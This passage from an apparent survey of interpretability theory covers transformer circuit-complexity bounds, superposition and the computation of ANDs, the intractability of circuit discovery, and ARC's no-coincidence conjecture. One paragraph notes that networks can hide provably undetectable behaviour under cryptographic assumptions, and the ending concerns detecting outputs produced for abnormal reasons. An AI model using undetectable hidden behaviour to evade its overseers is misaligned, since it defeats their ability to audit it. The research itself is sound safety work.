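*Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) had already given such a translation for transformers with fixed precision, using a weaker logic of counting. With a fixed number of bits, an attention head cannot spread its attention evenly over an arbitrarily long text, because the weight on each of n tokens, 1/n, eventually rounds to zero. The weaker logic cannot express "a's followed by equally many b's", although trained transformers have learned a harder version of that task. The rounding problem is unlikely to arise in practice, since Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that ordinary 16-bit numbers allow even attention over roughly 10⁸ tokens.

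The assumptions differ enough to be worth setting side by side:

| Result | Attention | Precision | Relation between lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within AC0 (Hao and colleagues) | Hard | No limit | Circuits may be unrelated |
| Exactly the star-free languages (Yang and colleagues) | Hard, earlier positions only | No limit | One formula for all lengths |
| Within uniform TC0 (Merrill and Sabharwal) | Soft | About log n bits | One program prints every circuit |
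| A sentence of majority logic (Merrill and Sabharwal) | Soft | About log n bits | One sentence for all lengths |

The soft-attention theorems limit what a transformer can compute in a single pass, which lets researchers rule out some hypotheses about a model. They also provide a logical language that can describe any single pass, but not a useful sentence in that language for a particular trained model. Like the gate-by-gate translation, the construction only rewrites the weights in another notation, so it shows that a sentence exists without making it readable.

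Merrill and Sabharwal see some promise for interpretation, because each part of a logical sentence states a condition on the input, whereas a transformer's internal modules map one set of hidden values to another. They conjecture that sentences with quantifiers nested only two deep are enough, and leave translating real models into logic to future work.

### Tracking five objects

A finite automaton with 120 states can read a list of n shuffles of five cups in a row and work out where the cups end up. Each shuffle is one of the 120 permutations of five objects, and the automaton only has to remember the current arrangement. But *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that a log-precision transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width cannot do this for every n unless TC0 equals NC1, the logarithmic-depth class. Most theorists believe the two classes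 differ.

The argument relies on a construction that Barrington published in 1986, which turns any NC1 circuit into a list of shuffles. Let "false" be a list that leaves every cup in place and "true" a list that moves all five cups round in a particular cycle. Suppose lists P and Q represent two statements in this way, with cycles σ and τ. Now perform P, then Q, then undo P, then undo Q:

P Q P⁻¹ Q⁻¹

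If P's statement is false, P and P⁻¹ do nothing, and Q and Q⁻¹ cancel. Likewise, if Q's statement is false, Q and Q⁻¹ do nothing, and P and P⁻¹ cancel. If both statements are true, the result is σ τ σ⁻¹ τ⁻¹. For σ = 1→2→3→4→5→1 and τ = 1→3→5→4→2→1, this is 1→3→2→5→4→1, which is again a cycle of all five cups, so the combined list computes AND. Following P with the fixed shuffle σ⁻¹ computes NOT, because the cups then stay in place if P's statement is true and move in a cycle if it is false.

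The output has the same form as the inputs, so one can nest the construction. Each level of AND gates makes the list about four times as long, so a circuit of depth log₂ n needs roughly n² shuffles, which is polynomial. If a fixed-depth transformer could track five cups through lists of any length, it could therefore evaluate every NC1 circuit, and so could its equivalent TC0 circuit.

The construction fails with four cups because expressions of the form σ τ σ⁻¹ τ⁻¹, nested three deep, always leave four objects where they were. Mathematicians call a group of permutations solvable if nesting these expressions to some fixed depth always has this result. Five is the smallest number of objects for which the group of all permutations is not solvable.

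### Shortcuts

A network with enough layers can still track the cups through any fixed number of shuffles. It can combine neighbouring shuffles into pairs, pairs into blocks of four, and so on, instead of going through them one at a time. Eight shuffles take three rounds and a hundred take seven. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the number of steps. They proved that transformers have a shortcut for every finite automaton, with depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length and a width that depends only on the number of states.

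If the automaton is solvable, a transformer can simulate it with a number of layers that depends on the number of states and not on the input length. This follows from the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965, which breaks such an automaton into counters that wrap around and memory cells that inputs can reset. One transformer layer can simulate either kind of part. For a counter, attention spread evenly over the inputs adds them up, and the feedforward network takes the remainder. For a memory cell, attention finds the most recent reset. However, the width guaranteed to be enough grows at least exponentially with the number of states. Some automata need far less. Two layers are enough to track an object that moves left and right along a line with a wall at each end, however long the line is.

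These results are about what weights could do, so Liu and colleagues also trained networks. For each of 19 automata, they trained GPT-2-style transformers with 1 to 16 layers on random 100-step input sequences to output the state after every step. On new sequences from the same distribution, the best networks were over 99% accurate on every automaton, including the one that shuffles five objects. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since 100 shuffles need only seven rounds of combination. But these figures are for the best of 20 training runs, and training was unstable.

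These procedures differ from the obvious program. For parity, a programmer would keep one bit and flip it at every 1. Liu and colleagues suspected that their transformers instead count all the 1s and then check whether the count is odd. If so, a transformer should fail on counts that were rare in training, even though the rule is the same. They measured accuracy for different numbers of 1s and found this pattern. The transformers also failed on longer sequences, while a recurrent network, which processes its input step by step, remained perfect on both tests.

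Someone who expected the network to run the step-by-step program would look for a running parity bit passed from each position to the next. The network may instead compute a total that the program never uses. The two procedures agree on almost all typical inputs, so comparing their outputs would not reveal the mistake until an unusual count came up. The pairwise method for shuffles poses a similar problem, because its intermediate values are the net effects of blocks of shuffles, such as steps five to eight, rather than arrangements of cups.

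Direct evidence about mechanisms is more limited. In networks trained on the line with walls, Liu and colleagues found attention heads that locate the nearest wall, as in their theoretical construction. They could interpret only a small number of simple models, and they do not claim that trained networks generally match the constructions in their proofs.

### Chain of thought, padding and looping

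The TC0 bound covers a single pass. A language model that writes intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, runs another pass for each new token and reads its earlier output each time, so the number of consecutive steps can grow with the problem. For the five cups, the model can write down the arrangement after each shuffle, and each pass then needs only the last arrangement and the next shuffle. When Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write out states this way, with attention biased towards recent tokens, the networks learned step-by-step solutions that kept working on longer sequences.

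With a polynomial number of written steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. Yang and colleagues credit this result to Jorge Pérez and colleagues, who used a form of hard attention that averages over ties, and to Merrill and Sabharwal, who gave a later version. The result shows that written steps can carry a computation, but not that a trained model's written steps do.

Recent work separates the effects of more workspace and more consecutive steps. Padding adds blank tokens to the input, which gives the model more positions to compute at but no more rounds. Looping adds rounds by applying the same block of layers repeatedly. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many blank tokens compute exactly TC0, so they can be translated into majority logic and back. If the number of loops also grows as (log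 n)^d, they compute exactly TC^d, the class of polynomial-size threshold circuits of that depth. Blank tokens alone are therefore not enough to solve the five-cup problem unless TC0 equals NC1, but blank tokens with about log n loops are.

*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that what padded transformers can compute depends on their precision. With constant precision they compute exactly AC0, and with growing precision TC0. The type of attention and the width hardly matter, as long as each position has enough memory to identify individual positions.

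### How the bounds compare with trained models

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) turned seven theories of transformers into predictions about 19 tasks, then trained small transformers on those tasks. Treating everything in TC0 as easy and everything else as hard gave the right answer on only 10 tasks. The star-free theory was right on 15, but it predicts failure much more often, which is an advantage when most tasks are hard, as they were here. It wrongly predicted that transformers would fail at majority, which they learned from inputs of up to 32 symbols and also solved at 256.

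Across the theories, predictions that a task is hard were much more reliable than predictions that it is easy. This is expected of TC0, since it is an upper bound and does not guarantee that training will succeed. Parity is in TC0, yet the networks could not fit even their training examples, which suggests that the problem was optimisation rather than what transformers can compute. Liu and colleagues' networks did learn parity at length 100, probably in part because they received the correct answer after every symbol during training.

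## How many logical operations a few neurons can carry

In a threshold circuit, each neuron is one gate, so a reader could label the neurons one by one. This doesn't work for every neuron in a trained network, because polysemantic neurons have no single label. The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis.

According to this hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Only d directions can be at right angles to one another in d dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap, and each active feature slightly disturbs the readings of the others. The disturbance stays small if few features are active at once. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern form of the idea to studies of word and image embeddings and links it to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements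 when most of the numbers are zero.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out to show superposition unambiguously in a network small enough to understand completely. The network squeezes a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx

y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction, adds a bias, and applies the ReLU.

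Elhage and colleagues trained a version with five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, the network put the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in the shape of a pentagon.

The pentagon shows how superposition works and how it fails. Suppose all five directions have length 1 and only feature 1 is on, with value 1. The dot products are 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours, and −0.81 for the other two. A bias of −0.31 removes the positive interference and the ReLU removes the negative, so only feature 1 remains, at 0.69. If features 1 and 3 are on together with value 1, their directions sum to a vector that points exactly along feature 2. The output is then positive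 for feature 2, which is off, and zero for features 1 and 3. If each feature is independently active 10% of the time, two or more are active together on only about 8% of inputs, and the network's overall error is lower with these mistakes than it would be if the network dropped three features.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same model with equally important features, and there a network can represent some features in superposition while leaving others out. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks.

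### The arithmetic of overlap

Overlap is much less of a problem in high dimensions. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions have coordinates of size about 1/√d, so their dot product is a sum of d terms of size about 1/d with random signs. Such a sum grows only as the square root of the number of terms, so the dot product has size about √d × 1/d = 1/√d.

For d = 1,000, two features therefore interfere by about 0.03. If 10 features are active, their contributions to any other reading also add up randomly, to about √10 × 0.03 = 0.1. A feature reads about 1 when it is on and about 0 when it is off, with noise of about 0.1 in both cases. A threshold at 0.5 is five standard deviations from both values, so it misreads about one feature in 3.5 million. A layer of 1,000 neurons could store a million features this way and misread at least one of them on roughly one input in four.

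With 100 active features, the noise rises to 0.32, and the same threshold gives the wrong value for about 57,000 of the million features. It is therefore essential that few features are active at once. The total number of features matters much less, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d.

### Computing ANDs with shared neurons

A logic circuit must compute new features as well as store old ones. For inputs of 0 or 1, a single neuron can compute AND:

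ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 inputs this way takes 499,500 neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) showed in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* how a layer can use far fewer neurons if its inputs are sparse. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and give it a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two inputs in its subset are on. To read the AND of a particular pair, they average the outputs of the neurons connected to both inputs.

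For example, take 10,000 neurons and connect each input to each neuron with probability 5%. A neuron then has about 50 inputs, and any pair of inputs shares about 25 neurons. If only that pair is on, all 25 neurons output 1 and so does the average. If one member is on along with some unrelated input, only the shared neurons that also happen to be connected to the unrelated input fire, about 5% of the 25. The average readings depend on how many inputs are on in total:

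| State of the pair | 2 inputs on | 10 inputs on | 100 inputs on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 1 | 1.4 | 5.9 |
| One on | 0.05 | 0.45 | 4.95 |
| Neither on | 0.0025 | 0.1 | 4.0 |

When two inputs are on, the layer computes what would otherwise take 50 times as many neurons. But no fixed threshold works for all three columns, because the readout for a pair with neither input on can be higher when many inputs are on than the readout for a true AND when few are.

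Hänni and colleagues proved that the number of neurons needed for a given worst-case error ε grows only as (log m)⁸/ε² for m inputs. For 1,000 inputs, (log m)⁸ is already about 5 million, ten times the number of input pairs, so this asymptotic guarantee becomes useful only for much larger m. If the inputs are in superposition, a single layer needs √m neurons, up to logarithmic factors. Deep circuits need about m^(2/3) because the construction inserts extra layers to correct errors that would otherwise grow from layer to layer.

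Training may produce different circuits from those in the proof, which uses sparse connections. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), a one-layer network trained on the same all-pairs problem learned dense circuits.

### Upper and lower bounds

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied a harder problem. Their network must compute a chosen list of m′ ANDs, with both inputs and outputs in superposition so that another layer can use the results. Changing only the weights must be enough to make the network compute any other such list.

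The lower bound uses a counting argument like Shannon's. Different lists require different weights, so the weights must contain enough bits to distinguish all the lists. There are about 2^1,880,000 ordered lists of 100,000 ANDs chosen from the 499,500 pairs of 1,000 inputs, so almost every list needs weights totalling at least 1.88 million bits. At 16 bits per weight, that is about 117,000 weights, or one layer with 343 inputs and 343 neurons.

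In general, a network needs at least on the order of m′ log m′ parameters and √(m′ log m′) neurons to compute m′ features, so n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. Ignoring constant factors, a thousand neurons can compute at most 100,000 features, although they can store exponentially many. To extend the bound to networks that make errors on some inputs, Adler and Shavit considered only tasks whose answers differ from one another on many inputs.

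The all-pairs layer uses fewer neurons than this bound allows, but it does not contradict the bound. "Every pair" is one fixed task with a one-line description, and the read-off weights specify which neurons to average for each pair. Hänni and colleagues do not count those weights as neurons.

Adler and Shavit also gave a construction that nearly reaches the bound, with about √m′ · log m′ neurons. When each input belongs to only a few ANDs, it works as follows:

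1. Assign each AND a random set of neurons, called its code.
2. Connect both of its inputs to exactly those neurons, with weight 1 and bias −1. After the ReLU, the neurons in the code are active if both inputs are on.
3. Average over each code, which dilutes the noise from codes that share neurons.
4. Write the results into a new superposed representation and round away the remaining noise.

Inputs that belong to many ANDs would interfere with too many codes, so the construction handles them separately. The basic version assumes at most two active inputs, and the resources it needs grow exponentially with the number of active inputs. The construction is therefore far from efficient for a real layer with dozens of active features.

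The lower bound also limits compression. Engineers shrink networks by storing each weight in fewer bits, deleting weights, or training a smaller network to imitate a larger one. None of these methods can take the example below 1.88 million bits without losing some of the ANDs. Cutting each weight from 16 bits to 4 would require four times as many weights. But about four fifths of the 1.88 million bits specify the order of the outputs, and Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their bounds are weaker when order doesn't matter. The bound still allows substantial compression of a network whose weights contain more bits than its task needs.

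By the same count, someone reading the network would need 1.88 million bits to write down an arbitrary list of 100,000 ANDs. Decoding the weights would make each AND clear, but the list could be shortened only if the ANDs followed a pattern.

### Reading formulas from the signs of weights

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) looked for such codes in networks trained by gradient descent. They mostly ignored the sizes of the weights and studied the pattern of positive and negative signs.

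In the main example from Adler and colleagues, a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons learned an OR of eight ANDs, with each input in exactly one AND. The raw weight matrix looks random. But when they put the columns of paired inputs side by side and kept only the neurons with a positive output weight, the two columns of each pair were almost identical. For example, inputs x₃ and x₁₁ both have positive weights on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. These neurons have negative biases, as an AND requires.

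Neuron 4 belongs to the codes of four different ANDs, so its activity alone doesn't show which AND is true. The inputs x₃ and x₄ belong to different ANDs and share only neurons 0 and 4. When both are on, they produce a weak signal, which neuron 3 cancels because its output weight is negative. When x₃ and x₁₁ are on, neuron 3 stays mostly quiet because the weights from these two inputs to neuron 3 have opposite signs.

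A simple program can recover the formula from the first layer's weights alone. It takes their absolute values and pairs each column with the column it correlates with most strongly. When the network had enough training data to learn the task, the program almost always recovered every pair. It assumes that the hidden formula consists of two-input ANDs.

A network can also learn a different formula from the one its trainers expected. Adler and colleagues trained a network to compute an AND of ORs and expected the hidden layer to compute the ORs. Instead, the hidden layer computed (NOT x) AND (NOT y) for each pair of inputs, and the output neuron returned 0 if any of these was true. The two formulas are logically equivalent, but only the second describes the steps the network took.

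They also trained a network with 128 inputs and 128 hidden neurons to detect four consecutive 1s. Each possible position of the four 1s had a code of about 13 neurons. A decoder that used only these codes gave wrong yes-or-no answers on about 7% of inputs, compared with about 1% for the network itself. The decoder also found the exact set of positions 83% of the time, although the network was never trained to report positions. The codes are evidently central to the computation but don't account for all of it.

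To see how far this scales, Adler and colleagues trained networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons on ORs of four-input ANDs. Errors began when the number of ANDs reached roughly the number of neurons. A packing argument explains why. About half the neurons have positive output weights, and about half of their input weights are positive. With j neurons and ℓ inputs, that leaves jℓ/4 positive weights. Each neuron in a code uses four of them, so k ANDs can have codes of about

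jℓ / (16k)

neurons each. For 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 ANDs, this gives two neurons per code, and the networks started to fail when codes became shorter than about that. They seemed to have no other method to fall back on.

As Adler and colleagues say, the networks did not really compute in superposition, because they never reliably computed more ANDs than they had neurons. In the main example, the network had 16 neurons for eight ANDs, enough for each AND to have two of its own, but training still produced overlapping codes. Adler and colleagues suggest that gradient descent is more likely to find an overlapping solution because there are many more of them than non-overlapping ones. If so, polysemantic neurons alone are not evidence that a network has too few neurons to keep its operations separate.

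Networks with several outputs had the same limit. With 32 hidden neurons, test accuracy was 97% for two formulas with 16 ANDs in total and 95% for three formulas with 24. With four formulas and 32 ANDs, error rates were around one third. For deeper networks, Adler and colleagues propose decoding one layer at a time, but have no method yet for getting past the first nonlinearity.

### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

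*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a small network that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, though it already raised doubts about whether this was computation in superposition. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the apparent success to an accident of the design. The network represented its inputs as random, slightly overlapping directions, and it had a connection that carried them past the neurons. Together these had the same effect as adding a small mixture of the other inputs to each target:

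y = ReLU(x) + Mx

The network did better by fitting the mixing term Mx. When Bhagat and colleagues removed the term, the network did no better than one that computes 50 functions perfectly and ignores the other 50. When the term was small, making it larger increased the network's advantage over that baseline.

A different training objective produced computation in superposition, or something close to it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing term and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. The fourth power gives large errors more weight, so ignoring half the functions leads to a high loss. The network then computed all 100 functions about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of a network that handles only half.

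Each function had a code of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codes. To check that the codes carry the information, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activity that one input produced and moved it to the neurons of another input's code. In every case they tested, the strongest output became the second input's. They also rebuilt the network from the list of codes and three numbers, and its loss was only 1.13 times the original network's. Hand-designed codes worked equally well, so the particular choice of neurons matters little. The remaining variation in the weights is only partly explained.

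This is good evidence that gradient descent can find computation in superposition, but weaker evidence that it usually does. When trained with the ordinary squared error, the same network computed only half the functions. Each function was also a ReLU of a single input, not a gate that combines several inputs.

### Gates that share neurons

Elhage and colleagues suggested that a real network may be noisily simulating a much larger, sparser network in which every feature has its own neuron. If so, there may well be a logic circuit to find, but its gates belong to the larger network, and researchers have to recover the features before they can trace the connections between them. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O’Neill and colleagues, 2026) links an account of why superposition arises to sparse coding, which aims to recover features by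 rewriting activations as combinations of a few of them (for example, with sparse autoencoders), and to behavioural tests of whether the recovered features match human concepts.

Superposition also changes how to test a proposed gate. In the 10,000-neuron example, a neuron with 50 inputs contributes to 1,225 different ANDs, and deleting it lowers the reading of each by only about 4%. Ablating single neurons would therefore make every gate look unimportant. It is better to intervene on a whole code, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did.

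An AND that an observer can read from a layer's activations is a gate in the network's computation only if later layers use it. Hänni and colleagues proved that even an untrained layer with random weights, if it is wide enough, lets an observer read off the AND of every pair of sparse inputs.

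## Proofs that an explanation can be hard to find

If a network spreads its gates over shared neurons, finding them requires a search. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ subsets of neurons (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), and any of them could be the circuit behind a given behaviour. A good algorithm might not need to try them all, but for many natural questions about networks, complexity theorists have proved that probably no algorithm is efficient in every case.

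Theorists count an algorithm as efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that an efficient algorithm can check. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether any setting of the variables makes a logical formula true. A proposed setting is easy to check, even though finding one may be hard. Satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that an efficient algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Theorists call a problem intractable if it is at least as hard as satisfiability, because hardly any of them expect an efficient algorithm for satisfiability to exist. An intractable problem can still have many easy cases.

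### The smallest set of inputs that fixes an output

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) used this yardstick to compare kinds of model. One of its queries is to find a minimum sufficient reason for a model's output on a particular input x, where the model's inputs and output are all 0 or 1. This is the smallest set S of input positions such that every input that agrees with x on S gets the same output as x. For example, if a network outputs 1 when at least 11 of its 20 inputs are on, and x has 15 inputs on, then any 11 of those 15 form a minimum sufficient reason, so there are 1,365 of them.

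The query is easy to answer for any single threshold gate. If the gate outputs 1 on x, an algorithm can first compute, for each input, how far the weighted sum would fall if that input took its less favourable value. It then starts with every input in S and removes them one at a time, smallest fall first, for as long as the sum would stay at or above the threshold even if all the removed inputs took their less favourable values. The inputs left in S are a minimum sufficient reason.

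With hidden layers, even checking whether a proposed reason is sufficient is intractable. Neurons can act as AND, OR and NOT gates, so a network can compute any logical formula, outputting 1 when the formula is true and 0 otherwise. If this network outputs 0 on an input x, the empty set is a sufficient reason exactly when no input makes the formula true. An efficient way to check sufficient reasons would therefore also solve satisfiability efficiently. Finding the smallest reason is harder still, because it means deciding whether there is a small set S of features such that every input matching x on S gets the same output. Problems of this form make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, which theorists believe is larger than NP.

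Barceló and colleagues also studied decision diagrams, which are flowcharts that read one input at a time and never read the same input twice on one path. Their results involve coNP, the class of yes-or-no problems where a "no" answer has evidence that can be checked quickly, and #P, the counting version of NP.

| Question about one decision | Decision diagram | Threshold gate | Multilayer perceptron |
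|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change to x that flips the output | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Smallest set of inputs that fixes the output | NP-complete | Easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does a given set fix the output? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many completions give 1? | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

This broadly supports the common belief that networks with hidden layers are harder to interpret than simpler models. But counting problems are just as hard for a threshold gate as for a deep network, and neither simple model is easier than the other on every question. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that complexity is the right definition of interpretability, and it ignores how long an explanation is. A threshold gate with 10,000 inputs can have a minimum sufficient reason of several thousand inputs, which is easy to compute but useless to a reader.

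They also proved that some queries are harder for deep networks than for shallow ones. But Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that finding a small sufficient reason is intractable even for networks with one hidden layer.

### The smallest circuit that keeps a behaviour

Most of Adolfi and colleagues' results concern a network's own parts. Given a multilayer perceptron, an input x and a number u, their basic query is to find a set of at most u neurons that still produces the network's output on x when all other neurons are set to zero. In the global version, the set must do this for every possible input.

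The query for a single input is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit takes one run, but finding one may take a very long search. The global query is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, because even checking a proposed circuit means covering all inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference in difficulty partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test dataset often fail on other inputs.

Even a small circuit can be hard to find. A network with 10,000 neurons has about 3 × 10³³ sets of ten. A useful algorithm would take only moderately longer on a larger network, even if its running time grew very rapidly with the size of the circuit. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption, no such algorithm exists, even if the network's depth, weights and numbers of inputs and outputs are also small.

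Accepting an approximate answer doesn't remove the difficulty. The proofs rule out efficient algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, and those that can get within any chosen percentage of it. They also rule out three kinds of probabilistic algorithm, including one that may fail in a small number of cases. The result about percentages doesn't by itself rule out an efficient algorithm that always stays within, for example, a factor of two of the minimum.

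Several other queries are hard too, but two useful ones are easy:

| What to find | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| At most u neurons that suffice for the output | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| At most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most u neurons that carry over another input's output when given its activations | NP-complete | NP-hard |
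| At most u neurons that overlap every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Neurons that are active on one set of inputs and not on another | Easy | Open |
| A sufficient circuit with one neuron it cannot lose | Easy | Open |

Finding neurons that respond to a concept is easy because one can check each neuron separately. But if the network stores the concept in superposition, there may be no such neuron.

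The last query in the table gives up most of what people want from a small circuit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate the difference with a toy network that computes the XOR of six parts:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0

The duplicates cancel, so the output is x₂. The circuit {v₁, …, v₅} still gives x₂ and breaks if v₁ is removed, which makes it "quasi-minimal", although most of it is superfluous. In {v₁, v₂, v₃}, removing any one part breaks the circuit, but removing v₂ and v₃ together does not. Removing any part or group of parts from {v₂, v₄} breaks it, but {v₁} is smaller and also gives x₂. So even a strict standard of minimality doesn't guarantee a unique explanation.

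A quasi-minimal circuit is easy to find by repeated halving. The method removes neurons in a fixed order. The behaviour is intact when no neurons are removed and gone when all N are, so at least one neuron must break it when removed after all the earlier ones. The method tests the halfway point, keeps the half that contains a change from intact to broken, and repeats. This takes about 20 tests for a million neurons. But if the first neuron in the order is indispensable, the method may return the entire network.

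Adolfi and colleagues use this to explain the mixed record of automated circuit discovery. An algorithm by Arthur Conmy and colleagues tries removing components one at a time, and leaves a component out if the behaviour barely changes without it. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find minimal circuits in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. Quasi-minimal circuits can pass many of the tests people apply to minimal circuits while containing many parts that do nothing.

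### Functions that look random

Cryptography gives another reason to expect that some networks are hard to understand. A pseudorandom function has a secret key, and nobody without the key can efficiently distinguish it from a function with a random truth table, even by choosing inputs and studying the outputs. In 1997 Moni Naor and Omer Reingold constructed pseudorandom functions that are simple enough for TC0, the class of small threshold circuits of constant depth. The key is a list of secret numbers a₀, a₁, …, aₙ. The function multiplies a₀ by every aᵢ whose input xᵢ is 1, and raises a fixed number g to that power, modulo a prime p:

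f(x) = g^(a₀ · a₁^x₁ · … · aₙ^xₙ) mod p

If decisional Diffie–Hellman, a standard problem in cryptography, is as hard as cryptographers believe, then some small threshold circuits compute functions that look random to any efficient observer of their inputs and outputs. Computing these functions consists almost entirely of multiplying a long list of numbers, which threshold circuits can do in constant depth.

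Yet this function can be written in one line. With 100 inputs and secret numbers of 256 bits, the key has about 26,000 bits, while the truth table of a random yes-or-no function of 100 inputs has about 10³⁰ bits. So a function can have a short description that cannot be found efficiently from its inputs and outputs.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers start from a better position because they have the weights. If a network is built directly from the formula, its weights include the key. To hide the key from someone with full access, the builder would also have to scramble the network so that nobody could work out how it was made, and proving that this works requires stronger assumptions. Under suitable cryptographic assumptions, a network can contain hidden behaviour that is provably undetectable.

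### Are trained networks the hard cases?

The usual reply to these theorems is that they concern worst cases. Theorists prove that a query is hard by translating a known hard problem into a network, so the network's weights come from that problem and not from training. People also often solve intractable problems in practice. Satisfiability solvers handle many large formulas from industry, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate the NP-complete circuit queries into satisfiability and use the same solvers.

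For pseudorandom functions, the reply is mostly right. Gradient descent is an efficient algorithm that learns from examples of inputs and outputs. If it could learn to predict a pseudorandom function on new inputs, its predictions could be used to distinguish that function from a random one, which the cryptographic assumption rules out. Ordinary training on examples therefore won't produce a network that computes such a function. The functions that training does find may still be hard to read, because a function can be easy to learn and have no description that a person can follow.

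The evidence is less clear for circuit queries. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have internal structure that makes the search easier, but think the evidence so far is against it, because current methods often disagree with one another and find unfaithful circuits. We would expect these results if trained networks were hard cases, but also if the methods simply used different definitions of a circuit. By contrast, the program that Adler and colleagues wrote for small trained networks recovered nearly every AND from the weights, but it was given the kind of formula to look for.

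A better test compares a fast method's circuit with the smallest possible one in a trained network. Hadad and colleagues did this for a 31-neuron network that recognises handwritten digits. They looked for blocking sets, which are groups of neurons from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. The size of the smallest collection with a neuron from each blocking set is therefore a lower bound on circuit size. In some runs, deleting neurons one at a time produced a circuit of exactly that size, which was therefore as small as possible. But 31 neurons have only about two billion subsets, and the result is little evidence of how the difficulty grows with network size.

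### The no-coincidence conjecture

Striking behaviour might always have an explanation that somebody could check, even if that explanation is hard to find. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, turns this idea into a precise conjecture. The Center took the idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who holds that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

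The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, whose gates lose no information, so that the circuit as a whole shuffles the strings of 3n bits. Say that a circuit has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and in a random shuffle each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing such an output. The chance that none of them does is

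(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10, this probability is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit can still have the property for a good reason. For example, if it flips every bit, inputs that end in zeros give outputs that end in ones.

According to the conjecture, there is an efficient checking program V that takes a circuit and a proposed explanation, written as a string of bits, such that:

- for every circuit with property P, some explanation of polynomial length makes V accept;
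- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no explanation does.

The Center first considered a simpler coincidence, a circuit that outputs 1 on every input, but V could handle that without an explanation by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Sampling doesn't work for property P, because a circuit could violate P on so few inputs that nobody would find one.

If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists think is false. The weaker version allows V to accept some circuits that lack property P. For example, suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the rest. Only 2ⁿ cases then matter, so the circuit has P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. The Center thinks V should accept this structure as an explanation, even though the circuit is more likely to lack P than to have it.

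The case for the conjecture is mostly intuition. Eric Neyman, a researcher at the Center, mentions experiments in which small circuits with the property, generated in one particular way, had very obvious structure. The Center suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by luck. Jacob Hilton adds that not every odd fact has to have an explanation. About a thousand statements can be specified with ten bits, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, around ten will be true by luck.

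The coincidence that matters to the Center is that a trained network has a far lower loss than a random one. If the principle extends from reversible circuits to neural networks, the network's structure contains an explanation of the low loss that a program can check. The Center does not expect people to understand such explanations, but wants to use them for tasks such as detecting when a network produces a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason. Of the four standards described earlier, these explanations would meet faithfulness and prediction but not readability. If the conjecture turned out to be false, the Center might stop believing that networks can be explained even in this sense.

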